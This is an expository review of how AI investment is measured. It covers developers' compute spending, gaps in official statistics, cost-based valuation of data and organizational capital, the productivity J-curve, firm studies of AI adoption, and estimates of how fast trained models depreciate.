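Quarterly national accounts are more up to date, but they cover technology as a whole. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in information processing equipment and software grew at annualized, inflation-adjusted rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Some commentators concluded that AI was responsible for most of the country's economic growth.

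Much of this hardware came from abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but factories in Asia make most of them, and they are often assembled into servers in other countries, including Mexico. Imports of computers, peripherals and parts were worth more than half of investment in information processing equipment. Subtracting technology imports cuts the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. On average, technology investment accounted for about a fifth of growth over the nine months.

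Carpinelli and colleagues also looked at growth by industry, which includes what technology companies produce and sell as well as what they invest. This raises the sector's contribution to 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. Neither calculation isolates AI, and the industries included do a lot of ordinary computing.

Subtracting imports is correct for GDP, but forecasts of AI capability should include them, because an imported server trains a model as well as a domestic one. Official figures may also miss some servers altogether, which is a more relevant problem for forecasting. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify AI servers as intermediate inputs and may struggle to price them.

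### What developers report spending

Company accounts are the best available test of the equal split between research and service. Epoch AI found enough data for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for serving | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
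| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All three spent more than half of their compute budget on research, and the two with the least revenue had the highest shares. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of research may therefore be too low for developers like these, but their total covers every AI chip in the country, including those that cloud companies rent to ordinary businesses. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies may well use most of their compute for service, so the overall estimate of research could be about right or too high.

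The totals point towards the second possibility. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its 2025 budget was around $17 billion. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. Even if both companies had used all of that compute for research, they would account for less than a quarter of the $109.6 billion. Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else would have to account for the rest, and Google and Meta don't report their research compute spending separately.

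The company data also roughly indicate how much compute-only estimates leave out. Staff costs were 34 percent of spending on research compute at MiniMax and 39 percent at Z.ai. Some of those staff work in sales or support, so wages would add less than these percentages to the cost of the models.

Korinek and McKelvey's national total grew about 2.4-fold a year, but spending at the frontier is growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year and OpenAI's tripling. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. With spending growing this quickly,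 annual figures are badly out of date by the time they are published.

Several other numbers in the news look like measures of AI investment but aren't:

- **Losses.** Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, traced $34 billion of this to an accounting charge. OpenAI's net loss that year was $60.4 billion and its operating loss $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on leaked accounts.
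- **Commitments.** Dina also reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of compute, largely without the right to cancel. This is nearly 60 times what it spent in the first half of 2026, and it becomes investment only as the company uses the compute to build models.
- **Capital spending by cloud companies.** Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for 2026. This pays for buildings and chips that serve many purposes, and adding it to developers' compute bills would count some of the same chips twice.

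Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative. They come from press reports of a projected 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. The loss that Dina reported is about $8 billion without the accounting charge. The two losses are defined differently, so the gap needn't be an error, but an outsider can't easily reconcile them. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

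### Why the figures are slow and incomplete

The largest gap in the figures concerns the biggest companies. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the three largest cloud companies don't formally separate AI from conventional cloud services in their accounts. Google and Meta also don't report the costs of their AI laboratories. Outside estimates therefore have very wide ranges. For example, Epoch AI estimates the compute of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

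Government surveys could in principle fill the gap, because companies often have to answer them, but the results are slow to come out. Goldschlag reviews the American surveys in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to ask firms in many industries about their spending on AI for the first time in its 2025 round. As of mid-2026, the Census Bureau had released only the 2023 results. With a similar delay, the first AI figures would come out in 2028. They would cover what firms pay for AI technology, which isn't the same as what developers invest in models.

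Changes in wording can also make survey results hard to compare over time. In its fortnightly business survey, the Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. The 18 percent figure for December 2025 comes from the new question, so comparing it with results from the old one would greatly exaggerate the spread of AI.

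Estimates of past years aren't final either. For their 2023 figures, Fonteneau and colleagues used patent shares from 2021 and extended the series for organizational capital and training, which ended in 2021, with a statistical forecast. Later data could change the results considerably.

Confidentiality rules are a harder problem in an industry with so few companies. If a statistical office published total research spending for a group of two firms, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn its rival's. Statisticians therefore withhold such results. Goldschlag found that about 28 percent of the state-level figures in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey were missing for this reason, even though the survey has thousands of respondents. A table of spending by frontier developers would probably be missing a larger share. Stock market listings help because they oblige companies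 to publish figures that a statistical office would have to keep secret.

Companies can also easily move intellectual property across borders on paper, which can distort national figures. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate AI research investment at €4.3 billion in Ireland and €3.9 billion in France. They apply AI shares of 8.2 and 7.6 percent, which implies that investment in all research is around €52 billion in each country, although Ireland has less than a tenth of France's population. Ireland's total is probably so high because foreign multinationals hold patents and software in Irish subsidiaries, so research done elsewhere appears as Irish investment. US investment could instead be understated. Carpinelli and colleagues note that American companies earn income from hardware made abroad, and that official statistics may not fully record this income as exports. They add that the prices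 subsidiaries of one company charge each other make it hard to tell where cloud revenue and profit arise.

A forecaster interested in the world frontier can mostly ignore where assets are owned, provided the forecaster counts each asset once, but ownership matters a great deal for comparing countries, which is what national accounts are for.

Company accounting causes a different distortion. Brookings notes that firms record most spending on building models, curating data and developing internal tests as an operating cost. A developer's balance sheet can therefore show computers and buildings but hardly any of the models that are its main product. Analysts have to reconstruct the investment from expense lines, as Epoch AI did, and decide which costs created something lasting. Developers that rent their compute are especially easy to miss, because their payments never count as capital spending,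 although the cloud company's purchase of the same chips does.

### Proposed remedies

Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI, built partly from their series for compute spending and capacity. Because their method starts from compute instead of revenue, the account would also include free chatbots, which produce no sales. BEA's satellite account for the digital economy is a precedent.

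Brookings would go further and give AI chips, data centers and cloud infrastructure their own category of investment. It would also have statisticians tag research spending on AI and large-scale data preparation. Because some companies run their systems in several countries, it recommends international tables that trace AI investment and services across borders. These tables would take years of cooperation between statistical agencies and would still depend on what companies disclose.

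The most useful addition for measuring capability would be a compulsory question about how companies divide their compute between research and service. It would be a much smaller change than a new classification of software and would improve the estimates more. A few dozen companies probably do most of the relevant research, and MiniMax and Z.ai have shown that developers can report the split. A satellite account compiled today would have to assume the split, as Korinek and McKelvey did, and publishing the result officially wouldn't make the assumption more accurate. Confidentiality might prevent the agency from publishing a breakdown by company or state, but it could possibly publish a national total, unless one or two companies dominated it.

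Brookings also proposes a faster indicator, the Generative AI Intensity Index, based on an idea from the policy group SeedAI. AI providers already count the tokens (fragments of text) their models process, because they charge by the token. Under the proposal, providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, and send statisticians totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the technical rules. Businesses would have no new forms to complete, and the results could appear almost immediately. Brookings compares the index to GDPNow, the Atlanta Federal Reserve's running estimate of GDP growth.

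The index would measure use, so it is a tool for forecasting diffusion and would reveal little about investment in new models. Tokens are also an unstable unit for measuring use, because models have been giving longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the length of responses to benchmark questions grows 2.2-fold a year, so a simple token count could double while people asked the same questions. If a company runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers, there is no provider to report its use. When a bank uses AI through a software supplier, the provider sees only the supplier, so the index could count the bank's tokens under the software industry.

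Rival providers would also have to share commercially sensitive data. Brookings proposes that they remove identifying details and aggregate the figures before sharing them, but because there are only a few large providers, a regional total might still reveal one company's business. Participation would probably have to be compulsory, since the index would jump whenever a large provider joined or left.

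## How are data and organizational change valued as assets?

Training data and redesigned workplaces are two of the main assets that a chip count leaves out. Firms rarely sell either, so statisticians usually value them at cost. Some economists instead infer their value from stock prices, on the theory that investors pay for everything a firm owns, including assets missing from its balance sheet.

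### Adding up the cost of data

BEA plans to value the data that organizations produce for themselves in much the same way as own-account software. Santiago Calderón sets out the steps:

1. Choose the occupations whose work plausibly produces lasting data, using official descriptions of what each job involves.
2. Estimate the share of working time that each occupation spends on producing data. The proxy is the share of online job advertisements that ask for relevant skills, such as digitization or database management.
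3. Reduce that share to avoid counting work twice. If the share is 40 percent but a fifth of the people in the occupation mainly do research, it falls to 32 percent. A similar reduction removes time spent writing software.
4. Multiply the share by the number of employees and their pay.
5. Scale up the result to include equipment, electricity and purchased services. The scaling factor is the ratio of total output to labor costs in two computing industries, averaged over ten years.

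As a formula:

investment in data = c × sum of (time share × pay × employees)

The sum runs over all the chosen occupations, and c is the scaling factor. Suppose a company employs 50 database administrators at $120,000 each. Their time share is 60 percent, so $3.6 million of their pay is for data work. If c is 2, the company invests $7.2 million in data.

The time shares are the weakest part of the calculation. The share is 90 percent for data entry clerks, 40 percent for both detectives and data scientists, 30 percent for accountants and 10 percent for software developers. A job advertisement that mentions a skill doesn't show how many hours the employee will spend using it. If 40 percent of advertisements mention database management, those employees might do it all day or for an hour a week.

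The shares are also fixed by convention for the whole period from 1997 to 2024 rather than measured each year. The recorded money value can grow only if firms hire more people in the chosen occupations, pay them more, or spend more on other inputs relative to labor. If a company replaces half of its data entry clerks with an AI system, this method will tend to record less investment in data, even if the company produces more data.

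By this method, American investment in own-account data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when the stock was worth $1,966 billion. An earlier BEA paper, *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings* (Santiago Calderón and Rassier, 2022), estimated investment at only $186 billion for 2021. That estimate covered only businesses, while the new one includes government. However, the new method also excludes data analysis, which should make the total smaller. Three more years of growth at the average rate would add less than a fifth, so most of the difference probably comes from changes in method.

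The scaling factor has also changed. The earlier paper multiplied wages by 2.52, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank. BEA's summary of its recent work, *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, lists the time shares, the definition of the asset and the depreciation rate among the choices still under discussion.

### What the new asset does to measured growth

*The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) puts these estimates into a growth account, which divides economic growth among its sources. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of measured capital and labor. The table gives average contributions for 2002–2024 in percentage points a year.

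| Source of growth | Without own-account data | With own-account data |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology (IT) capital | 0.380 | 0.513 |
| – of which own-account data | – | 0.153 |
| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Labor | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| TFP | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| GDP growth | 2.203 | 2.275 |

Including data raises the contribution of IT capital by about a third, but raises measured GDP growth by only 0.07 percentage points. About half of data's contribution is therefore growth that the accounts already recorded elsewhere, some of it as productivity growth. If the true time shares were half those used, data's contribution would be roughly half as large too.

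The data series' slow growth is its most revealing feature for AI forecasting. After adjusting for prices, investment in data grew by an average of 4.5 percent a year. Its share of private investment in intellectual property fell from about 36 to 32 percent because investment in software grew faster. The biggest contributors to the series are business and finance staff, computing staff and office clerks. Because the series measures record keeping across the whole economy, a boom in collecting text for AI models would barely affect it.

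### Training data at cost

Much training data may fall outside the new asset. BEA's definition covers only digital records of observable phenomena, and it excludes purchased data and data used in research. A developer's training text is used in research on models, so its cost would probably be counted as research spending. The total could still be right, but no separate figure would show how much training data the country's developers have accumulated.

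Cost would also be a poor guide to how useful the data are. In this invented example, a developer has four collections of text that would each improve its next model by the same amount.

| Collection | What the developer spent | Value at cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, scraped | $5 million on crawling and filtering | $5 million |
| Articles, licensed from publishers | $60 million in fees | $60 million |
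| Text generated by an older model | $20 million on compute, $1 million on staff | $21 million |
| Transcripts of customer calls, five years old | $30 million when new | $4 million |

Scraped web pages cost AI developers little because other people paid to write them. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) treats proprietary data as capital used in developing AI, and shared data as a source of productivity growth. A developer that trains on the open web therefore appears unusually productive, while one that trains on its own archive appears to have more capital than most. If websites began to block crawlers and charge for access, measured investment would jump even though developers had no more text than before.

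A licence fee is a real price, but it depends on how well the publisher bargains, how much the developer fears a lawsuit, and what the text adds to a model. If five developers license the same archive, adding up their fees counts the archive five times.

BEA's formula would undervalue generated text because it starts from wages. With a scaling factor of 2, the $1 million of staff costs in the table would give a value of $2 million, less than a tenth of what the developer spent. A statistician could fix this by asking about compute directly. It's harder to decide whether generated text is data at all, because a model's output doesn't obviously record an observable phenomenon. As with own-account software, the value of generated text at cost would also fall if the older model became cheaper to run.

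The call transcripts are valued at $4 million because BEA's proposed method writes off a third of the remaining value each year. Yet a better model might make them useful in ways nobody had in mind when the company stored them. The transcripts would then gain value without anyone spending money on them, and sum-of-costs valuation, which adds up spending, would record no gain. Coyle (2026), in *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles*, questions whether this approach still works when AI makes unstructured data easier to use. Coyle also points out that it can omit spending on security and on the design of data systems.

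Sum-of-costs valuation is a reasonable way to record what firms spent on data. A forecaster estimating how the data will affect a model's performance needs other evidence, such as experiments that compare the same model trained with and without the data.

### Organizational capital at cost

In the cost approach to organizational capital, economists start with the fixed share of managers' pay that Corrado and colleagues counted as investment, then add the firm's spending on management consultants and staff training.

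Suppose an insurer pays its managers $50 million a year, and economists assume that managers spend a fifth of their time improving the organization. Adding $6 million for consultants and $4 million for training to that $10 million of managers' time brings the estimate of organizational investment to $20 million. If the insurer then rebuilds its claims department around AI and its managers spend two-fifths of their time on the project, true investment rises to $30 million, with other spending unchanged. The estimate stays at $20 million because it still assumes a fifth. If the insurer instead gives its managers a 10 percent raise and reorganizes nothing, the estimate rises by $1 million.

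This makes the approach much better at estimating the rough size of organizational investment than at detecting changes in it. Regular surveys of how managers spend their time would help detect changes, though managers may find it hard to separate time spent improving the firm from time spent running it.

The asset is also unusually hard to price. Coyle distinguishes knowledge that a firm can write down and sell, such as standard software or a brand, from capabilities that depend on the particular firm, such as its management or its relationships with suppliers. Such knowledge may have a market price, but firm-specific capabilities seldom do. AI may move the boundary by turning some of what experienced staff know into something the firm can record and copy. Coyle isn't sure where an AI agent would fit.

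Adopting AI can also destroy organizational capital. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that older factories that adopted AI often dropped management practices that had been working well. This explained roughly half of those factories' productivity losses. An economist adding up costs would count the managers' time and the consultants' fees as new capital, and would keep depreciating the old practices at the usual rate as if the factory still used them.

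### Inferring intangibles from stock prices

Suppose a company owns buildings and machines worth $100 million, has no debt, and has a stock market value of $250 million. If investors price it correctly and it earns no monopoly profits, it must own another $150 million in assets that aren't on its balance sheet. Economists can use this reasoning to estimate the value of intangibles without knowing what the company spent on them.

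Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, applied it to listed American companies from 1962 to 2017, with more than 260,000 yearly observations. They estimated how much a company's market value differed with each extra dollar of ordinary assets and of accumulated research spending:

market value = a + b × total assets + q × research stock

They found that b was very close to 1, so investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar. Their basic estimate of q was 2.7. It fell to about 1.8 when they also included accumulated selling and administrative spending, a rough proxy for organizational capital. Their other versions gave estimates between 1.5 and 2.8. They concluded that each dollar of research capital goes with about a dollar of hidden capital, and possibly as much as $2.50.

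They had no comparable company-level data for computers and software, so they borrowed a multiplier from earlier research, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the data were compatible with anything from about $4 to $20. They used $10 for their main results, implying $9 of hidden capital for every dollar of software.

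Hidden capital is only one possible explanation for a number that large. Another is that well-run companies may buy more software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a correlation, not testing whether intangibles cause high valuations. Their estimates for research also vary substantially from year to year. A company's accumulated know-how probably doesn't change that quickly, so some of the variation must come from investors' moods or changes in expected profits.

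This method works particularly badly for AI developers. Suppose a developer owns servers worth $100 billion and its market value is $1 trillion. The method would attribute the remaining $900 billion to intangible capital. Some of that is presumably the value of its models and the skills of its organization. But some may reflect profits that investors expect because the developer has few rivals, and some may reflect investors' hopes for models it hasn't built yet.

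If investors then become more optimistic about AI and the developer's value doubles, its measured intangible capital rises from $900 billion to $1.9 trillion, even though it has made nothing new. A forecaster who treats this increase as evidence that AI will progress faster is partly repeating the investors' forecast. The problem gets worse if the forecaster also consults experts and benchmark results, because investors have looked at them too.

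Stock prices can still be useful because investors lose money when they are wrong, and some know a great deal about the industry. But it's better to treat a stock price as a market forecast than to convert it into a capital stock and treat the result as an independent measurement.

### The productivity J-curve

Official accounts leave out organizational capital, so statisticians don't count it as output when a firm builds it or as an input when the firm uses it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that these omissions make productivity growth look too low at first and too high later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

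A hypothetical insurer with 100 employees handles 100 claims a day. It spends a year redesigning its claims process.

| Year | Staff handling claims | Staff redesigning the process | Claims per day | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 104 | +15.6% |

Measured productivity falls in the second year because ten people are working on the redesign, which statisticians don't count as output. It rises above its original level in the third year because the insurer is using the finished redesign, which they don't count as an asset. If the redesign was worth what it cost and the four extra claims are a normal return on it, true productivity hasn't changed.

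For a whole economy, the correction is:

true growth = (1 − h) × (measured growth − s × u) + h × i

Here growth means TFP growth, and h is hidden investment as a share of total output, which includes that hidden investment. Hidden investment grows at rate i. The stock of hidden capital grows at rate u and earns income equal to a share s of measured output. The last term adds back the output that statisticians missed, and s × u removes the growth that came from using hidden capital.

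| | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity growth | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden investment, share of total output (h) | 5% | 5% |
| Growth of hidden investment (i) | 40% | 2% |
| Income from hidden capital, share of measured output (s) | 2% | 7% |
| Growth of hidden capital (u) | 40% | 6% |
| True productivity growth | 2.2% | 1.6% |

In these invented figures, measured growth doubles while true growth falls by more than a quarter. Anyone who saw only the official figures would conclude that the technology had just begun to raise growth.

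The formula also shows that a large amount of hidden investment needn't distort productivity growth much, because the two errors largely cancel when investment and the stock grow steadily together. The distortion is large when hidden investment is speeding up or slowing down.

The published results fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got them using a simpler version of the formula, which assumes that hidden capital grows as fast as measured capital.

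| Type of investment | Market value per dollar of capital | Corrected TFP level compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Estimated for each year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
| All three | – | 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

Research has little effect on the correction because companies have invested in it at a steady rate for decades. Software has the largest effect because spending on it was still growing faster than other investment, but this result also depends most on the borrowed multiplier. If the multiplier were $2 instead of $10, each dollar of software would bring $1 of hidden investment instead of $9. The correction would then be much smaller, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it noticeable and growing.

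The J-curve's correction for hidden investment doesn't explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. Official annual productivity growth was 1.23 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. With the correction, the gap is 1.49 points, because the correction raises growth in both periods but by more in the earlier one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also calculated that hidden AI investment would have to be worth $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible spending on AI, to explain the missing growth of 2017. They called this "not implausible", which is fair given a multiplier of $10 for software. But that multiplier is so uncertain that it could make almost any shortfall look plausible, so the calculation is a weak test of the explanation.

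The same flexibility makes current productivity statistics hard to interpret. Ma (2026) described a debate in February 2026 about whether the US economy had reached the rising part of the curve. A supporter of the theory can attribute weak productivity to firms still investing, and strong productivity to returns on that investment. Testing the theory requires measuring the hidden investment separately, which brings back the problem of managers' time.

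### Tests on firms that use AI

Studies of individual firms can at least check whether a firm's performance dips after it adopts AI and later recovers. McElheran and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far. They helped the US Census Bureau design questions about AI for its 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, and combined the answers with official data on sales, staff and capital. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

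After adjusting for size, industry, management, other digital technology and capital, McElheran and colleagues found that plants with more AI were less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP). Without these adjustments, plants that used more AI produced more, but they were also larger and better equipped.

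Other unmeasured differences between plants could still distort this figure. McElheran and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on differences in AI use that come from an outside cause. The cause they chose was whether the plant's manager reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. With this method, they estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent.

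The second estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It also assumes that a manager's view of the plant's AI skills is related to the plant's performance only through AI use. They controlled for management practices and the share of staff with degrees, but some other connection could easily remain. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity didn't predict which plants used AI, so the effect probably isn't just a result of struggling plants adopting it.

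Some evidence suggests later gains. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent. These results cover only surviving firms, so they overstate the recovery for all the firms that adopted AI. McElheran and colleagues also didn't know what year each firm began using AI, so they couldn't say how long the dip lasts.

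Their explanation of the dip differs from the accounting explanation in the original J-curve, where much of the fall is a measurement error that better statistics would remove. Plants that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought industrial robots and cut staff, which suggests that production was really disrupted. Both explanations can be true, because lost output is part of what a firm invests in reorganizing, like the insurer's ten missing claims. But not every lost sale should count as investment, because firms learn nothing from some disruptions and some firms never recover.

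The factory data are from 2021 or earlier and so predate the spread of generative AI. More recent studies offer less support for a clear J shape:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Siedschlag and Duran (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* | Compares firms in a small open economy that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, before and after | Average gains are small, delayed and short-lived |
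| Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), *Firm Data on AI* | Survey of almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | About 70% of firms use AI, but over 80% report no impact over three years |
| Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* | Survey of nearly 750 corporate executives | Labor productivity gains are positive and vary by sector |

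The delay that Siedschlag and Duran found before gains appeared fits the theory. They also found that the gains soon faded, which doesn't fit, because an investment in organizational capital should keep producing gains for years. At firms that used AI for particular purposes, including marketing and business administration, they found larger gains that were immediate and lasting. Those firms seem to have avoided the dip, perhaps because such tools require little reorganization.

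The two surveys of executives appear to disagree, but they used different samples, and executives' impressions are a rough measure of productivity. Executives might also credit AI with time saved on individual tasks but overlook the staff hours spent making it work.

None of these studies estimates the monetary value of each firm's reorganization. Without that estimate, a forecaster can't distinguish a firm that invested heavily and is still waiting for a return from one that bought an AI tool and changed nothing, because both may report no gain so far.

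## How fast does a trained model lose value?

A model's weights don't wear out, so it depreciates almost entirely through obsolescence. A model from 2024 works as well today as it did at release, but few customers would pay the original price for it if they could buy something better. The depreciation rate determines how much of a year's spending adds to the stock of model capital and how much only replaces lost value.

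Until recently, no one had estimated how fast AI models lose value, so statisticians would have had to use the rate for software or research. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the rate for AI models from sales.

### The first year of a model version

Zhang and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived web pages. A version is one fixed set of weights sold under one name. Because the weights never change, customers who leave a version must be leaving either for something else on the market or because its service has become worse. Adjusting for speed, delays and price barely changed the results, so poor service explains little of the loss.

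The main results cover 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability when they launched. Zhang and colleagues started measuring four weeks after launch, to give buyers time to adopt the new version. The median version then lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks, three-quarters within 20 weeks, and about 96 percent after a year.

They express this as a rate of 3.2 log points a year. A loss of d log points leaves a fraction e^(−d) of the original value, so at this rate a model loses about 96 percent of its value in a year. Their other measures range from 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or annual losses of 91 to 97 percent.

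These figures describe a version's share of revenue, which can fall much faster than the revenue itself. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8 percent lower than at the start.

Shares are still the right basis for depreciation as national accountants define it, because they compare assets of different ages on the same date. If a new van rents for $100 a day and a year-old van for $80, a van depreciates by 20 percent in its first year, even if a tourist boom has doubled both prices since last summer. Accountants record the effect of the boom separately, as a revaluation. Market growth likewise raises the revenue of old and new models together. When Zhang and colleagues compared versions of different ages in the same week, they found somewhat lower rates of about 2.9 log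 points a year for frontier versions and 2.0 to 2.3 for all versions. This comparison leaves out versions that developers had withdrawn, so it probably understates the loss.

A developer deciding whether a model will pay for itself needs to consider market growth. OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than the largest developers' revenue. If the whole market grew at the developers' pace, the median version's revenue would fall by 67 to 78 percent in a year. With a 60 percent profit margin, a model that cost $100 million to develop would need annualized revenue of about $260 million to $310 million within a month of launch to pay for itself.

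OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually quickly. They are mostly software developers who can switch by changing one name in their code. OpenRouter's data doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model before they rely on it. The data also leaves out AI companies' own chatbots, but these usually move users to the new model on release day, so old versions may lose traffic there at least as fast as on OpenRouter.

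The rate of decline also depends on the type of work. A frontier version's share of programming traffic halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play traffic took about seven months to halve and its share of translation traffic didn't decline. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so the overall rate is close to the rate for programming.

### Who takes the revenue

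A developer keeps its customers when its own new model replaces its old one, but loses them when a rival's model does. Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate the two cases by comparing sales before and after each release, because leading versions faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. A version's share fell by 0.26 log points on average in the four weeks after one of these releases, but it also fell by 0.24 in the rare four-week periods without one.

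They instead worked out which models gained the share that each version lost. For a fixed point of comparison, they assumed that the own appeal of versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stayed constant. They then used any further fall in those versions' combined share to measure how much the alternatives had improved. On this basis, newer rival models gained 84 percent of the average first-year loss, and the developer's own newer models gained 14 percent. Price changes to older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

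Rivals' share of about four-fifths is a reasonable central estimate, but it comes from only 28 versions and depends on the method. It falls to about two-thirds under another definition of a frontier version, and to 53 percent if the comparison group must be at least a year old. Allowing for customers who prefer to stay with the same developer raises the share taken by the developer's own successors to about a third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Its share fell by three-quarters in the four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, although rivals also launched comparable models during that time.

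Zhang and colleagues also derived a formula for the rate at which a version loses share:

rate = θ × (1 − s) × a

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to differences in capability, s is the version's own market share, and a is the yearly growth in its competitors' capability. They measured capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. Their estimates were 2.74 for θ, 0.016 for s and 1.03 for a, which give a rate of 2.8 log points a year. This differs by at most a tenth from the loss to other products that they measured directly, without using θ or a. A model's depreciation rate therefore depends on how fast AI is improving, whereas a van's depends partly on wear.

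### What a developer carries forward

Developing a model also produces data, training methods, computing systems and partly trained models that the developer can reuse. Zhang and colleagues treat this carried-over capability as a second asset and estimate that it depreciates by 39 to 50 percent a year (0.5 to 0.7 log points).

This estimate is based on 47 occasions when a release clearly raised a developer's capability relative to the average of the five leading developers. The typical gain was 0.51 standard deviations of capability in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The estimated rate of decline is 0.74 log points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42. Counting only larger jumps gives 0.47, with an interval that includes zero. The estimate is therefore much less certain than the one for versions. It also assumes that the asset's value shrinks in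 proportion to the developer's lead. Developers' revenue gains from these releases showed no measurable decline within a year, though that result is also imprecise.

### From depreciation to net investment

Net investment is what remains of gross investment after subtracting depreciation. Under the perpetual inventory method, a capital stock K that grows at rate g and depreciates at rate d requires gross investment of (g + d) × K a year. Of this, d × K replaces lost value and g × K enlarges the stock, so:

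net share of gross investment = g / (g + d)

The table applies this formula with g set to 1.0 log point, so spending grows about 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew at roughly this rate between 2024 and 2025.

| Asset | Depreciation, log points a year | Loss in a year | Net share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 3.2 | 96% | 24% |
| Capability carried into later models | 0.5–0.7 | 39–50% | 59–67% |
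| Prepackaged software, official rate | 0.80 | 55% | 56% |
| Own-account software, official rate | 0.40 | 33% | 71% |
| Research by software publishers, official rate | 0.25 | 22% | 80% |
| Research by scientific research firms, official rate | 0.17 | 16% | 85% |
| Servers, companies' own accounts | 0.28–0.33 | 24–28% | 75–78% |

A developer that spends $1 billion on versions therefore adds about $240 million to its stock. The same spending on carried-over capability, which depreciates at a rate of 0.6, would add about $630 million. A statistician who used the official depreciation rate for own-account software would record $710 million in either case. These figures are in money terms. Adjusting for the falling price of new capability would raise the share of version spending that adds to the stock from about 24 percent to about 41 percent at most.

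The official software rates have a weak basis. According to an older BEA document, nobody had studied how software depreciates, so the agency put it in a default class. BEA calculates these rates by dividing 1.65, an average from studies of equipment, by the asset's expected service life, so a five-year life gives a rate of 33 percent. The research rates have better support. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated them from data on companies' profits and found that they varied by industry and were generally above the 15 percent that economists had traditionally assumed.

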